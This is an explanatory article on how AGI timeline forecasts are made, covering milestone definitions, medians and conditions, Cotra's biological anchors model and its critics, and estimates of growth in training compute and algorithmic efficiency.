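# Short and long AGI timelines: how the forecasts are made and what they assume

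## What a timeline forecast says

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most intellectual work at least as well as people. An AGI timeline is a probability distribution over the date when it arrives. Forecasting groups, AI researchers and company leaders publish such timelines, usually as a single year, and those years differ widely. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group best known for the scenario *AI 2027*, thought that AI able to take over AI research entirely would probably arrive during 2027. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, asked a large panel of AI experts when AGI would arrive, and their median answer was 2050.

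Much of that gap is disagreement about AI, but some of it arises because the forecasters set different thresholds for what counts as AGI, report different points of the probability distribution, and assume different things about the world in the meantime.

### The milestones

The term "AGI" is too vague on its own to make a forecast checkable. *AI Futures Model* (2025), the post that introduced the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, uses the term only as a loose label for a set of narrower milestones.

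The nearest of the group's main milestones is the Automated Coder (AC). *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines it as the point at which the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model uses a more exact definition. A system is an AC if it could replace every human coder at a present-day AI company, using 5% of the company's computing power, and work would go on as fast as it would with human coders and no AI. The system does not have to beat today's engineers working with today's AI tools.

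A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) must also have research taste, which is skill at choosing which experiments to run and interpreting their results. It can think up experiments as well as write the code for them, whereas an AC can code experiments that somebody else thought up. With a SAR, the company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In the model, a SAR using 1% of the company's computing power must match the research taste of a staff in which every researcher is as skilled as the best one. It must also pass the AC test, so it cannot arrive before an AC.

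Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) matches or beats the best human experts in nearly every kind of intellectual work. When the AI Futures Project gives a date for AGI, it means TED-AI. To qualify, a system must be able to fully automate 95% of the remote jobs in the United States, given the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare. It doesn't have to do all of these jobs at once, but it must be able to do any tenth of them using half of the country's AI computing power. The group admits that its model translates skill at AI research into general ability only very roughly.

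Forecasters disagree about how many years separate these milestones. At the end of 2025, Eli Lifland, one of the group's forecasters, had a median of mid-2032 for AC and January 2035 for TED-AI, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). Forecasters who expect automated research to speed up its own progress put the milestones closer together. They usually call the stretch up to AC or SAR "timelines" and the stretch from there to superintelligence (AI far beyond the best humans) "takeoff". METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, forecasts only timelines in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). The note treats coding and research taste as one skill, so its date doesn't exactly match either AC or SAR.

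Other forecasters use a different threshold. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked its panel to predict when more than half of the panelists would agree that a certain kind of AI system exists. The system must be commercially available and outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. An AI that could do all this inside a company's own data centre would not count until the company sold it and most of the panel agreed that it qualified. Waiting for release and agreement might add some years to the date, but probably not two decades.

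The AGI question on Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, has four conditions, one of which concerns robotics. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, in which the careers charity 80,000 Hours reviews expert forecasts, argues that this definition is too strict in some ways and too loose in others. It requires physical skills that a useful remote worker would not need, but it leaves out long projects and original scientific insight, so a system could meet it and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

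The wording of a question can change a forecast by decades. In 2023 Katja Grace of AI Impacts and her colleagues asked thousands of published AI researchers when unaided machines would outperform humans at every task, and the median answer was 2047. When they asked when all human occupations would become fully automatable, the median was 2116. The 69-year gap is hard to justify because, as 80,000 Hours points out, occupations are bundles of tasks. Respondents may have been thinking of jobs that people would reserve for humans, such as the priesthood, or they may not have thought the questions through.

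Company leaders tend to give the vaguest forecasts. At the start of 2025 they put AGI two to five years away, but 80,000 Hours notes that the definition is unclear. Anthropic has been more specific than most, predicting "powerful AI" by early 2027, but even this claim had to be made more precise before it was testable. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* works out a precise version and considers the prediction unlikely to come true.

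### Median, mode and spread

A forecaster's median is the date by which they give the milestone a 50% chance of arriving. The mode is the year they consider most likely. In AI timelines the two usually differ, because a milestone cannot arrive earlier than today but can arrive very late, which stretches the distribution to the right.

Suppose someone gives the milestone a 5% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, and spreads the other 50% thinly over the following decades. The mode is 2027, even though this person thinks there is an 80% chance that the milestone will not arrive that year. The median is the end of 2029.

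The best-known case of confusion is over *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025. In it, AI automates coding early in 2027 and reaches superintelligence within about a year. In November 2025 they added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year at publication, but that their medians had been "somewhat longer". In April, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and his co-author Eli Lifland's was 2031.

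Lifland says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* that the dates in *AI 2027* roughly matched Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing, and that moving the events to 2028 or 2029 later would have required a lot of rewriting. Scott Alexander, who wrote the final text, says in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that the team kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's mode and because changing it would have been annoying.

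Even the term "mode" can be ambiguous. In the forum thread *It looks like AI 2027 was posted on April 3rd, 2025?*, one of the scenario's authors placed most of the team's modes around 2027 to 2028. A commenter objected that picking the likeliest next event at every step does not lead to the likeliest end date. If each stage of a long project has only a small chance of dragging on, a story written step by step contains no delays, while most real sequences would contain a few. The objection is statistically sound, but how far it applies is less clear, since Lifland says the team never worked out in detail what it was optimising for.

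Several newspapers, including the *Guardian* and the *Independent*, later compared the old modal year with dates from the group's new model, which used median settings. That comparison exaggerates the delay. It also mixes a person's overall judgement with a model's output, and the two can differ by years. In December 2025, the model's forecast for AC with Lifland's settings was late 2030. He set his own median at mid-2032, mainly to allow for mistakes in the model and for training data shortages that were not included in it.

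A median also doesn't show how sure the forecaster is. In August 2026 three members of the AI Futures Project published full distributions for AC. Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance by January 2027, 50% by November 2027 and 90% by April 2030. Brendan Halstead's dates for the same three points were January 2027, January 2029 and January 2050, and Lifland's were June 2027, January 2030 and October 2070. Their dates span five months at the 10% point, a little over two years at the median, and four decades at the 90% point. All three took very early arrival seriously but disagreed about how likely the whole approach was to stall.

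In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and the other half from disagreement between experts. A panel's median is therefore a poor guide to what any one member believes. The median can also shift without anyone changing their mind, because members may have joined or left the group (*A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026*, 2026).

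### Conditions

Most careful forecasts are conditional. The AI Futures Project's August 2026 forecasts assume that development goes "as fast as is technically feasible". Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote the project's November update, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, in some haste after a new METR report on Anthropic. Their update assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown".

That condition makes the date earlier than it would be in an unconditional forecast. For example, a hypothetical forecaster gives SAR a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 if nobody slows down, and a 30% chance to a slowdown that would push it past that date. The overall chance of SAR by the end of 2027 is then 0.7 × 0.6, or 42%, so the median falls after 2027. The group's members are calling for such a slowdown, so their forecast describes what they expect if that call fails.

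The Forecasting Research Institute's condition has a similar effect for a different reason. The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel would recognise AGI before 2100, and the 2050 date applies only if it does. Under the same condition, experts gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The unconditional median is the year when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, because 80% of 62.5% is 50%. That year lies between 2050 and 2065, at about 2057 if the probability rises evenly. This figure is rough, since the medians of many people's answers do not add up to one person's distribution, but it shows that "experts expect AGI in 2050" slightly overstates their forecast.

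Many company leaders state no conditions for their forecasts, so readers can't tell whether the forecasts allow for regulation, a shortage of money or chips, or a pause by the leaders' own companies.

### What forecasters measure

Nobody can measure the distance to AGI directly, so forecasters extend the trend of something they can measure. Five quantities recur.

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer. Forecasters measure training compute, the total computation used to make a model, in FLOP. *AI 2027* estimates that GPT-3 took 3 × 10²³ FLOP and GPT-4 took 2 × 10²⁵, nearly 70 times as much.

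Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a chosen reference year. If a company uses ten times as much compute, and its new algorithms need only a third as much for the same result, its effective compute rises thirtyfold.

METR tracks the time horizon of AI models, which is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. A task's length is the time a skilled human would need to do it, which may be far longer than the AI takes. In May 2026 a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes at 80% success.

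The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), produced by the research institute Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one score per model, so forecasters can still follow progress after older tests have become too easy. Anthropic keeps an internal counterpart, the AECI. A score on either index does not correspond to any particular job, so forecasters need a further estimate to link it to a milestone.

Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, so 2x means they work twice as fast. In August 2026 Kokotajlo estimated that coding uplift was 2x and that AC corresponds to 20x. Coding uplift is narrower than the speed-up of AI progress as a whole, which also depends on research ideas and computing power for experiments.

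### The standing forecasts

The table gives each group's latest dated value. The Metaculus value comes from the site's own question list of 26 July 2026. In February, according to 80,000 Hours, Metaculus users had given AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033.

| Forecaster | Date made | Milestone | Median | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | 10 November 2026 | SAR | 2027, for every author | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
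| AI Futures Project | 10 November 2026 | TED-AI | Near the end of 2027; authors give 35–65% before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Metaculus users | 26 July 2026 | AGI by a four-part test that includes robotics | October 2032 | None |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) | April–May 2026 | Most panelists agree that AGI exists | 2047 | It happens before 2100 |
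| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | Most panelists agree that AGI exists | 2050 | It happens before 2100 |
| AI Impacts, published AI researchers | 2023 | Machines outperform humans at every task | 2047 | Science continues without major disruption |
| AI Impacts, published AI researchers | 2023 | All occupations fully automatable | 2116 | Science continues without major disruption |

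The forecasts in these rows were made at different times and use different definitions. AI Impacts ran its survey before most of the progress that the other forecasters were reacting to. The AI Futures Project's forecast is the newest and the least settled. The project warns of possible modelling errors, and three months earlier even Kokotajlo, its most bullish forecaster, gave SAR no more than a 50% chance before 2029. The forecasters' August medians for AC are also out of date, since a SAR in 2027 implies an AC by then. Zvi Mowshowitz, who read the same evidence for his newsletter thezvi, put the chance of SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He would still be surprised if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028, assuming nobody slows down.

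Short and long forecasts that use the same milestone and conditions still differ on two questions. The first is how far current systems are from the milestone. Kokotajlo wrote in December 2025 that he could not tell whether full automation of coding needs a time horizon of one month at 80% success or of a hundred years.

Forecasts also depend on whether progress speeds up or slows down. When Kokotajlo replaced the accelerating time-horizon trend in his model with a steady exponential and changed nothing else, his forecast for AC moved five years later, to 2034. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts appear to expect even slower progress. When their survey opened in April 2026, the longest time horizon at 80% success was an hour and a half, and their median forecast for reaching eight hours was 2030. At the four-month doubling time Kokotajlo saw in recent models, the time horizon would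 reach eight hours in early 2027.

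## Estimating the compute AGI needs from the brain and evolution

The human brain shows that general intelligence is possible, so one way to estimate how far AI has to go is to estimate how much computation nature used to produce it. If AI needs a similar amount, and the amount companies can afford grows steadily, forecasters can calculate the date of AGI from the gap between the two amounts and how fast it closes. The best-known forecast of this kind is *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety work. When staff at Epoch AI later compared five explicit timeline models, they gave hers half of the total weight.

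Cotra forecast transformative AI (TAI), AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. In AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), she quantified this as a tenfold rise in world economic growth, from about 3% a year to about 30%. TAI need not be AGI, since AI that only complements human workers could be transformative. AGI might also take years to become transformative, because AI in a data centre could match human workers well before it affected growth that much.

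### From the brain to a training run

The calculation starts with the brain's computing speed, which Cotra put at about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses (connections between nerve cells), each of which fires about once a second. If each firing counts as a few FLOP, the total is around 10¹⁵ FLOP per second.

She then assumed that a transformative model built with 2020 methods would need ten times as much, or 10¹⁶ FLOP per "subjective second", the time the model takes to do what a person does in one second. A tenfold penalty is fairly mild, because human-made technologies tend to be ten to a thousand times less energy-efficient than their natural counterparts.

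The next step is the size of the model. Neural networks perform a fairly stable number of FLOP for each parameter (a number that training adjusts). From that ratio Cotra estimated about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. Larger models need more training data, and her formula multiplies three quantities:

Training FLOP = FLOP per subjective second × effective horizon length × number of data points

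The number of data points grows a little more slowly than the number of parameters, with an exponent of about 0.8. The effective horizon length is the subjective time that one data point takes up. A model learning to predict the next word gets feedback about once a second, while one learning a new profession might have to practise for months before anyone could tell whether it had succeeded. METR's time horizon is a different quantity, since it measures the tasks a finished model can do, not how the model learned them.

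If the effective horizon is a year, or about 3 × 10⁷ seconds, and the model needs one data point per parameter, training requires (10¹⁶ FLOP per second) × (3 × 10⁷ seconds per data point) × (3 × 10¹⁴ data points), or about 10³⁸ FLOP. With a horizon of half a minute, the requirement would be a million times smaller.

Cotra called the horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty. To illustrate this, she did a side calculation that assumed a fixed share of the training data goes to the shortest skills, the same share of the remainder to the next shortest, and so on. The effective horizon is 4.4 years if that share is 20%, but only 15 minutes if it is 80%. In 2020 nobody had evidence to choose between these values.

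### The six anchors

Cotra could not determine the horizon, so she split the neural-network estimate into three hypotheses and added three more based on other biological quantities. All six are estimates of the training compute that TAI would have needed with 2020 algorithms.

| Anchor | Starting point | Median requirement (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation in one brain from birth to age 32 | 10²⁷, or 10²⁸ after an adjustment | 5% |
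| Short-horizon neural network | Brain-sized model, data points of about 32 seconds | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | Brain-like speed, but only as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium-horizon neural network | Brain-sized model, data points of about 9 hours | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long-horizon neural network | Brain-sized model, data points of about a year | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | Computation in all animal nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
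| None of these | More than the evolution anchor predicts | No estimate | 10% |

The genome anchor rests on the fact that evolution searched through compact genomes that grow into brains, rather than through all possible brains. The human genome is about 750 megabytes. If researchers could search in the same way, they would need far fewer parameters and far less data. Cotra doubted that they could, because the hypothesis implies that a mouse-sized system able to learn a new video game within an hour would have cost only about $2 million to train in 2020, and nobody had built one.

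For the evolution anchor, she multiplied the roughly 10¹⁶ seconds since the first neurons by the computation all animals perform per second. Most of that computation happens in tiny worms called nematodes. About 10²¹ of them, at 10,000 FLOP per second each, perform 10²⁵ FLOP per second, which brings the total to 10⁴¹ FLOP. This is a generous estimate of what AGI needs, because natural selection wasted much of that computation. Training AlphaStar, DeepMind's AI for playing the computer game *StarCraft*, took about 10²³ FLOP, less than evolution used in one second by this count. AlphaStar was still far more capable than the earliest animals with neurons.

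The weights are Cotra's judgement. She gave an 80% chance that the long-horizon requirement or a smaller one would be enough, but she could see how someone else might say one in three. For the last 10% of the weight, the model assumes that TAI does not arrive this century.

### Testing the lifetime anchor

The lifetime anchor is the easiest to check against later events. A brain that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for 10⁹ seconds, or about 32 years, performs 10²⁴ FLOP in total. Training GPT-4 took an estimated 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twenty times as much, and GPT-4 did not transform the economy. With the methods of that time, matching the computation of a human upbringing was clearly not enough for AGI.

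Cotra didn't expect the compute a brain uses in a human lifetime to be enough to train AGI, because AI learns from far more data than people do. GPT-3 was trained on the equivalent of about 100 human lifetimes of text, and AlphaStar played for the equivalent of 10,000 lifetimes. Babies may also inherit a sense of faces, objects and language that a model has to learn from scratch. She therefore multiplied the requirement by about 1,000, a figure she called somewhat arbitrary, which put the median at 10²⁷ FLOP.

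She then made what she called an "efficient markets" argument that if TAI cost only a little more to train than AlphaStar, which cost around $1 million, some company would already have trained it. She therefore ruled out requirements below 10²³ FLOP and reduced the probability of those between 10²³ and 10²⁷ FLOP. This removed about 30% of the lifetime distribution and moved its median to 10²⁸ FLOP.

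GPT-4's raw compute is still 50 times below the unadjusted median of 10²⁷. But Cotra's requirements assume 2020 algorithms, and algorithms have improved. In Scott Alexander's retrospective, discussed below, effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year. At that rate, GPT-3's 3 × 10²³ FLOP in mid-2020 grows to about 4 × 10²⁸ by mid-2025, which exceeds both the unadjusted and adjusted medians. If efficiency gains on language tasks carry over to TAI, which is uncertain, more than half of the lifetime anchor's probability has been ruled out. The overall forecast hardly changes, because the anchor had only 5% of the weight.

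### From a requirement to a date

The second half of the model estimates when somebody could afford the training run. It multiplies the money a company would spend by the FLOP a dollar buys, and lowers the compute requirement each year as algorithms improve. The probability of TAI by a given year is the share of the requirement distribution that falls within the amount of compute affordable that year.

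Cotra assumed that the largest training run would cost $1 billion in 2025 and that spending would then double every two years until 2040. After that, spending would grow more slowly, to a maximum of 1% of the largest economy's output. The price of compute would halve every two and a half years, and the compute needed for a given result would halve every two to three and a half years, depending on the anchor.

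With these inputs, Epoch AI reports an 8% probability by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, with a median of 2052. The curve flattens late in the century because the gains in algorithms and hardware run out after 45 to 50 years. *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* points out that only economic growth adds compute after that.

People quote both 2050 and 2052 as Cotra's median. Her model's median for when the required compute becomes affordable is 2052, while her own median for the arrival of TAI was 2050. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) quotes her explanation of how the two relate. She expected the model to overestimate the chance of TAI in the first few years, since data, testing and regulation also take time, and to underestimate it late in the century, since somebody may have found a completely different route by then. Between 10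 and 50 years ahead she couldn't tell which effect was larger, so she used the model's output as a rough estimate of the chance of TAI.

The range around that median was wide from the start. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* lists medians of 2040 for her aggressive inputs, 2050 for her best guess and 2090 for her conservative inputs. The chance of TAI by 2036 was 45% with the aggressive inputs and 2% with the conservative ones.

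In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her median to 2040. She gave transformative AI a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. Her main reasons were a lower bar for what counts as transformative, a greater chance that short-horizon training would be enough, and faster progress than she had expected. Possible regulation and the size of the necessary investments were reasons to expect a later date.

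### The same model with other people's inputs

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on existential risks, the XPT, with 169 participants. Some of its questions were close to the inputs of Cotra's model. Hadshar (2023), in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, put the superforecasters' median answers into that model and left Cotra's training requirements unchanged.

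| Input or output | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ in 2025 (2022 estimate) | 7 × 10¹⁷ in 2024 |
| Price of compute halves every | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
| Spending on it doubles every | 2.5 years on average | 8.4 years |
| Compute needed for a fixed result halves every | 2–3.5 years | 1.6 years |
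| Chance that TAI is affordable by 2050 | 46% | 20% |
| Median for TAI | 2050 | About 2090 |

Hadshar's companion post gives the last figure as about 2080. The median is around 2065 if the fast end of the superforecasters' 90% range is used as the input, and after 2100 if the slow end is used.

The spending trend accounts for more of the difference than any other input. Spending that doubles every 2.5 years grows about a thousandfold over 25 years, while spending that doubles every 8.4 years grows eightfold. The superforecasters' answers imply that the largest training run in 2050 will cost about $300 million.

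That part of their forecast soon proved wrong. By 2023 the most expensive known training run had already cost more than they expected for 2024, and hardware was cheaper than the low end of their 90% range. Some of the differences between their inputs and Cotra's came from the tournament's questions, which asked for the retail price of chips, while Cotra allowed for bulk discounts, and covered algorithmic progress only in image recognition. The superforecasters also seem not to have accepted the model itself. With their inputs, it gave about a 35% chance of TAI by 2070, but when asked directly they put the chance below 4%.

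### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the forum LessWrong and has warned about AI for decades, rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). The first of the essay's imagined dialogues is with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 projected strong AI for about 2010. Yudkowsky takes such failed forecasts as a sign that people have repeatedly derived dates from biology without learning anything about when AI will arrive.

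His main argument is that evolution and AI researchers work so differently that the compute evolution used is almost no help in estimating how much researchers will need. The amount AI needs depends on what its designers know, and a new method can reduce it suddenly. Cotra's model represents progress in algorithms as a smooth curve, so it doesn't allow for a new method replacing deep learning.

He also thought the model's date was predictably too late, whichever method eventually produced TAI. If deep learning would only get there around 2050, researchers would have three decades to find something faster.

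Yudkowsky wrote Open Philanthropy's side of the dialogue himself. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, his imagined opponents reply that the model already includes algorithmic progress and is not very sensitive to it. They add that the same method, applied in earlier years, would also have pointed to about 2050, so the date does not simply move back as time passes. Yudkowsky's character is not persuaded, and predicts that somebody will publish a biological estimate of 30 more years when AGI is only two years away.

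*Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* argues that most of the critique targets assumptions Cotra did not make about how developers will build TAI and how closely timelines should follow the compute estimates. Her 2050 figure was a judgement informed by the model, and she had listed reasons why it might differ from the model's output.

Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy made a narrower claim for the method in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, a post on his blog, Cold Takes. He agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard, but still found the method useful for setting bounds, which require less evidence than a point estimate. If evolution produced intelligence by blind search with 10⁴¹ FLOP, engineers probably won't need more, even if nematodes are no guide to the most likely figure.

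The upper bound is loose, however. With all the weight on the evolution anchor, the model's probability of AGI reaches 50% only around 2090 and then stays near 50%. The model also depends on computers continuing to get cheaper. The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that the whole model amounts to assuming that Moore's law, the long fall in the price of computing, will continue, since even an absurdly expensive method would then eventually become affordable.

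David Roodman, who reviewed a draft in April 2020, objected mainly to what he called its "ecumenical" approach of spreading weight across rival anchors. But in his 2026 Astral Codex Ten retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander reports that keeping only the brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the forecast date, because the anchors on either side roughly cancel out.

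### Two variants from 2023

Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, extended Cotra's model in 2023. In his compute-centric model, AI gradually takes over the tasks of AI research, which speeds up progress in algorithms and hardware and brings full automation sooner. His best guess was that training AGI would take about 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. Alexander gives Cotra's original median as 2053 and says Davidson's version moved the date to 2043.

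Epoch AI's Direct Approach, also from 2023, replaces the biological starting point with measurements of language models. Scaling laws describe how a model's predictions of human text improve with training compute. As the predictions improve, a judge needs to see more text to tell the model's writing from a person's.

For example, suppose each word of the model's text gives the judge evidence that multiplies the odds by 1.01 on average. The judge then needs about 460 words to reach odds of 100 to 1. If the model improves until each word multiplies the odds by only 1.001, the judge needs about 4,600 words. Once the judge needs more words than a scientific paper or some other valuable piece of work contains, the model should be able to stand in for a person who produces such work.

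The compute requirement depends on the length of the chosen task. It is an upper bound, because an AI could do useful research without writing indistinguishably from a human. Hadshar quotes Epoch's target as human-level performance "on a transformative task". With its default settings, the approach gave a median forecast in the 2030s. It avoids guesses about brains and worms, but it has to extend the scaling laws far beyond the models that researchers have measured. It also assumes that an AI that imitates written work well enough can do the work.

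### Which inputs failed and which held

Alexander's retrospective relies on a 2025 review by John Crox, who compared the inputs of Cotra's and Davidson's models with Epoch's data for 2020 to 2025. Cotra and Davidson were close on how fast spending would grow and how fast compute would get cheaper. Their main error was in algorithmic efficiency, which they expected to improve by about 30% a year but which tripled each year in Epoch's data. They also made a smaller error by not accounting for longer training runs.

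Cotra warned that of all her inputs, she had spent the least time on how quickly algorithms improve. Her main source was a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown, which measured how much compute it took to match AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012. By 2019 it took 44 times less, a halving every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, since researchers can't optimise directly for something nobody has built.

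A halving every 16 months is an improvement of about 70% a year, so the estimate would have been far too low even without her adjustment. Alexander thinks this is because AlexNet was an easy target on which researchers had already made most of the possible gains. Later work found that the measured pace can vary tenfold with the difficulty of the task.

Alexander says that Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but that it actually grew 10.7-fold. When Crox put Epoch's numbers into Davidson's model, its AGI forecast moved from 2043 to 2030. That is a bigger change than Davidson had produced by adding automated research.

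The table shows how much this one error matters. It starts from GPT-3's 3 × 10²³ FLOP in mid-2020 and gives the year in which effective compute would reach each anchor's median at a constant growth rate. This calculation is much simpler than either model. Neither growth rate could continue for decades, because the size of the economy limits spending, so Cotra's own dates are later than those in the middle column.

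| Anchor | At 3.6-fold growth a year | At 10.7-fold growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime, adjusted (10²⁸) | 2028 | 2024 |
| Short horizon (10³¹) | 2034 | 2027 |
| Genome (3 × 10³³) | 2038 | 2030 |
| Medium horizon (3 × 10³⁴) | 2040 | 2031 |
| Long horizon (10³⁸) | 2046 | 2034 |
| Evolution (10⁴¹) | 2052 | 2037 |

With faster growth, the choice between short and long horizons, which differ ten-million-fold in compute, shifts the forecast by about seven years. The imagined reply that the model is not very sensitive to algorithmic progress was therefore wrong. In 2022, Marius Hobbhahn, who leads the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, had already guessed that algorithms would improve faster, and he criticised the model for using single values for such inputs instead of distributions. This made the model too confident, and it gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical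 median.

Alexander thinks Yudkowsky reached the right conclusion, but partly for the wrong reason. No new paradigm has replaced deep learning, which improved much as Cotra's framework implied, but faster. Yudkowsky's argument that AGI would arrive before 2050 one way or another has held up better, although he gave no date of his own that could be checked in the same way.

Alexander's retrospective is less secure in its claim that the short-horizon anchor is "ruled out" because AI systems can already do most tasks that take people seconds. The anchor concerns the length of the data points in training, not the length of the tasks a trained model can do. Models that learned mainly by predicting the next word can now do tasks that take people hours, which suggests that short-horizon training can produce more capable models than Cotra first assumed. She had reached that conclusion by 2022.

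The other is his verdict that the corrected model would have been prescient. Its date of 2030 matches what many forecasters now expect, but AGI has not yet arrived to confirm it. The original forecast could also still be right even if AGI comes as soon as those forecasters expect, because Cotra was predicting an economy that grows by about 30% a year. That could still be decades away if physical industry, regulation or slow adoption holds back growth after AI has matched people at intellectual work.

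## Extrapolating compute growth and its limits

When Crox put Epoch AI's growth rates into Davidson's model, the model's date for AGI moved 13 years earlier. Many newer forecasts leave out the biological anchors and extrapolate effective compute directly. Larger training runs and better algorithms have made models more capable at a fairly steady pace, so a forecaster who expects both to continue can project capability forward. The date depends on how fast training runs grow and algorithms improve, how much capability this adds, and when it slows.

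### Training compute

Training compute for frontier language models has grown about 5x a year since 2020 (90% interval 4x to 6x), doubling every 5.2 months, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Epoch AI lists Grok 4, which xAI launched in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 25 times the estimate for GPT-4. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) puts growth over the past decade slightly lower, at about 4x a year.

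Companies achieved this growth by buying more chips, switching to better ones and training for longer. The cost of a frontier training run has risen 3.5x a year and chip performance per dollar has risen 49% a year, which together imply that training compute grows roughly 5x a year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that data on closed models are limited after early 2025, so the growth rate is less certain for the newest models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that if the trend continued until 2030, the largest training runs would use roughly 3,000 times as much compute as today's.

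### Algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency is harder to measure than compute itself, because companies rarely publish what resources they used to train a model and benchmarks soon become too easy. The main estimates of its growth range from about 3x to 60x a year.

The 3x figure comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues, who fitted a statistical model to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, relating performance to number of parameters, amount of training data and release date. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that the study found the compute needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is an efficiency gain of 2.7x a year, which most people round to 3x. The study covered only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text.

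*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) used newer models and a capability score that combines many benchmarks. Its main method gives 6x a year, but two alternatives give 10x and 20x, according to the review of such estimates in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. These figures also include some gains from post-training, the later stages in which companies teach a model to follow instructions and solve problems.

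*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025), an analysis for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the highest estimate. For each of a dozen capability levels, Scher drew a line through the models that had set a new record for reaching it with the least compute. The slopes ranged from 2x to 30,000x a year, with a median of 16x and a weighted average of about 60x.

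One commenter took that spread as a sign that the method was unreliable, and suspected that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B were largely responsible for the result, since their developers had probably used extra compute to make up for inefficient algorithms. Scher reran the analysis without them, and the average fell to 44x while the median stayed at 16x. The commenter withdrew the objection about those two models but still thought the estimate too high, because developers increasingly tune models to do well on benchmarks and because reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, move some of the compute from training to use.

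Scher's figure is also higher because it measures catch-up, the rate at which later developers reach a level others have already reached. Later developers can train a small model on the output of a larger one, a technique called distillation. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities and took 3% as much compute to train. Distillation reduces the compute needed for existing capabilities without necessarily producing new ones. An AGI forecast needs the rate of progress at the frontier, and measuring that directly would require knowing how old methods would have performed with far more compute than anyone used on them.

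The frontier estimates also have problems. Ho's statistical models assume all companies have equally good methods at any given time. According to one critique, correcting for this could make the growth rate up to nine times slower. The Epoch AI review accepts that this critique is potentially devastating. With updated data, the 95% interval around the 3x estimate runs from 1.5x to 64x. The review's author guesses 10x a year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x.

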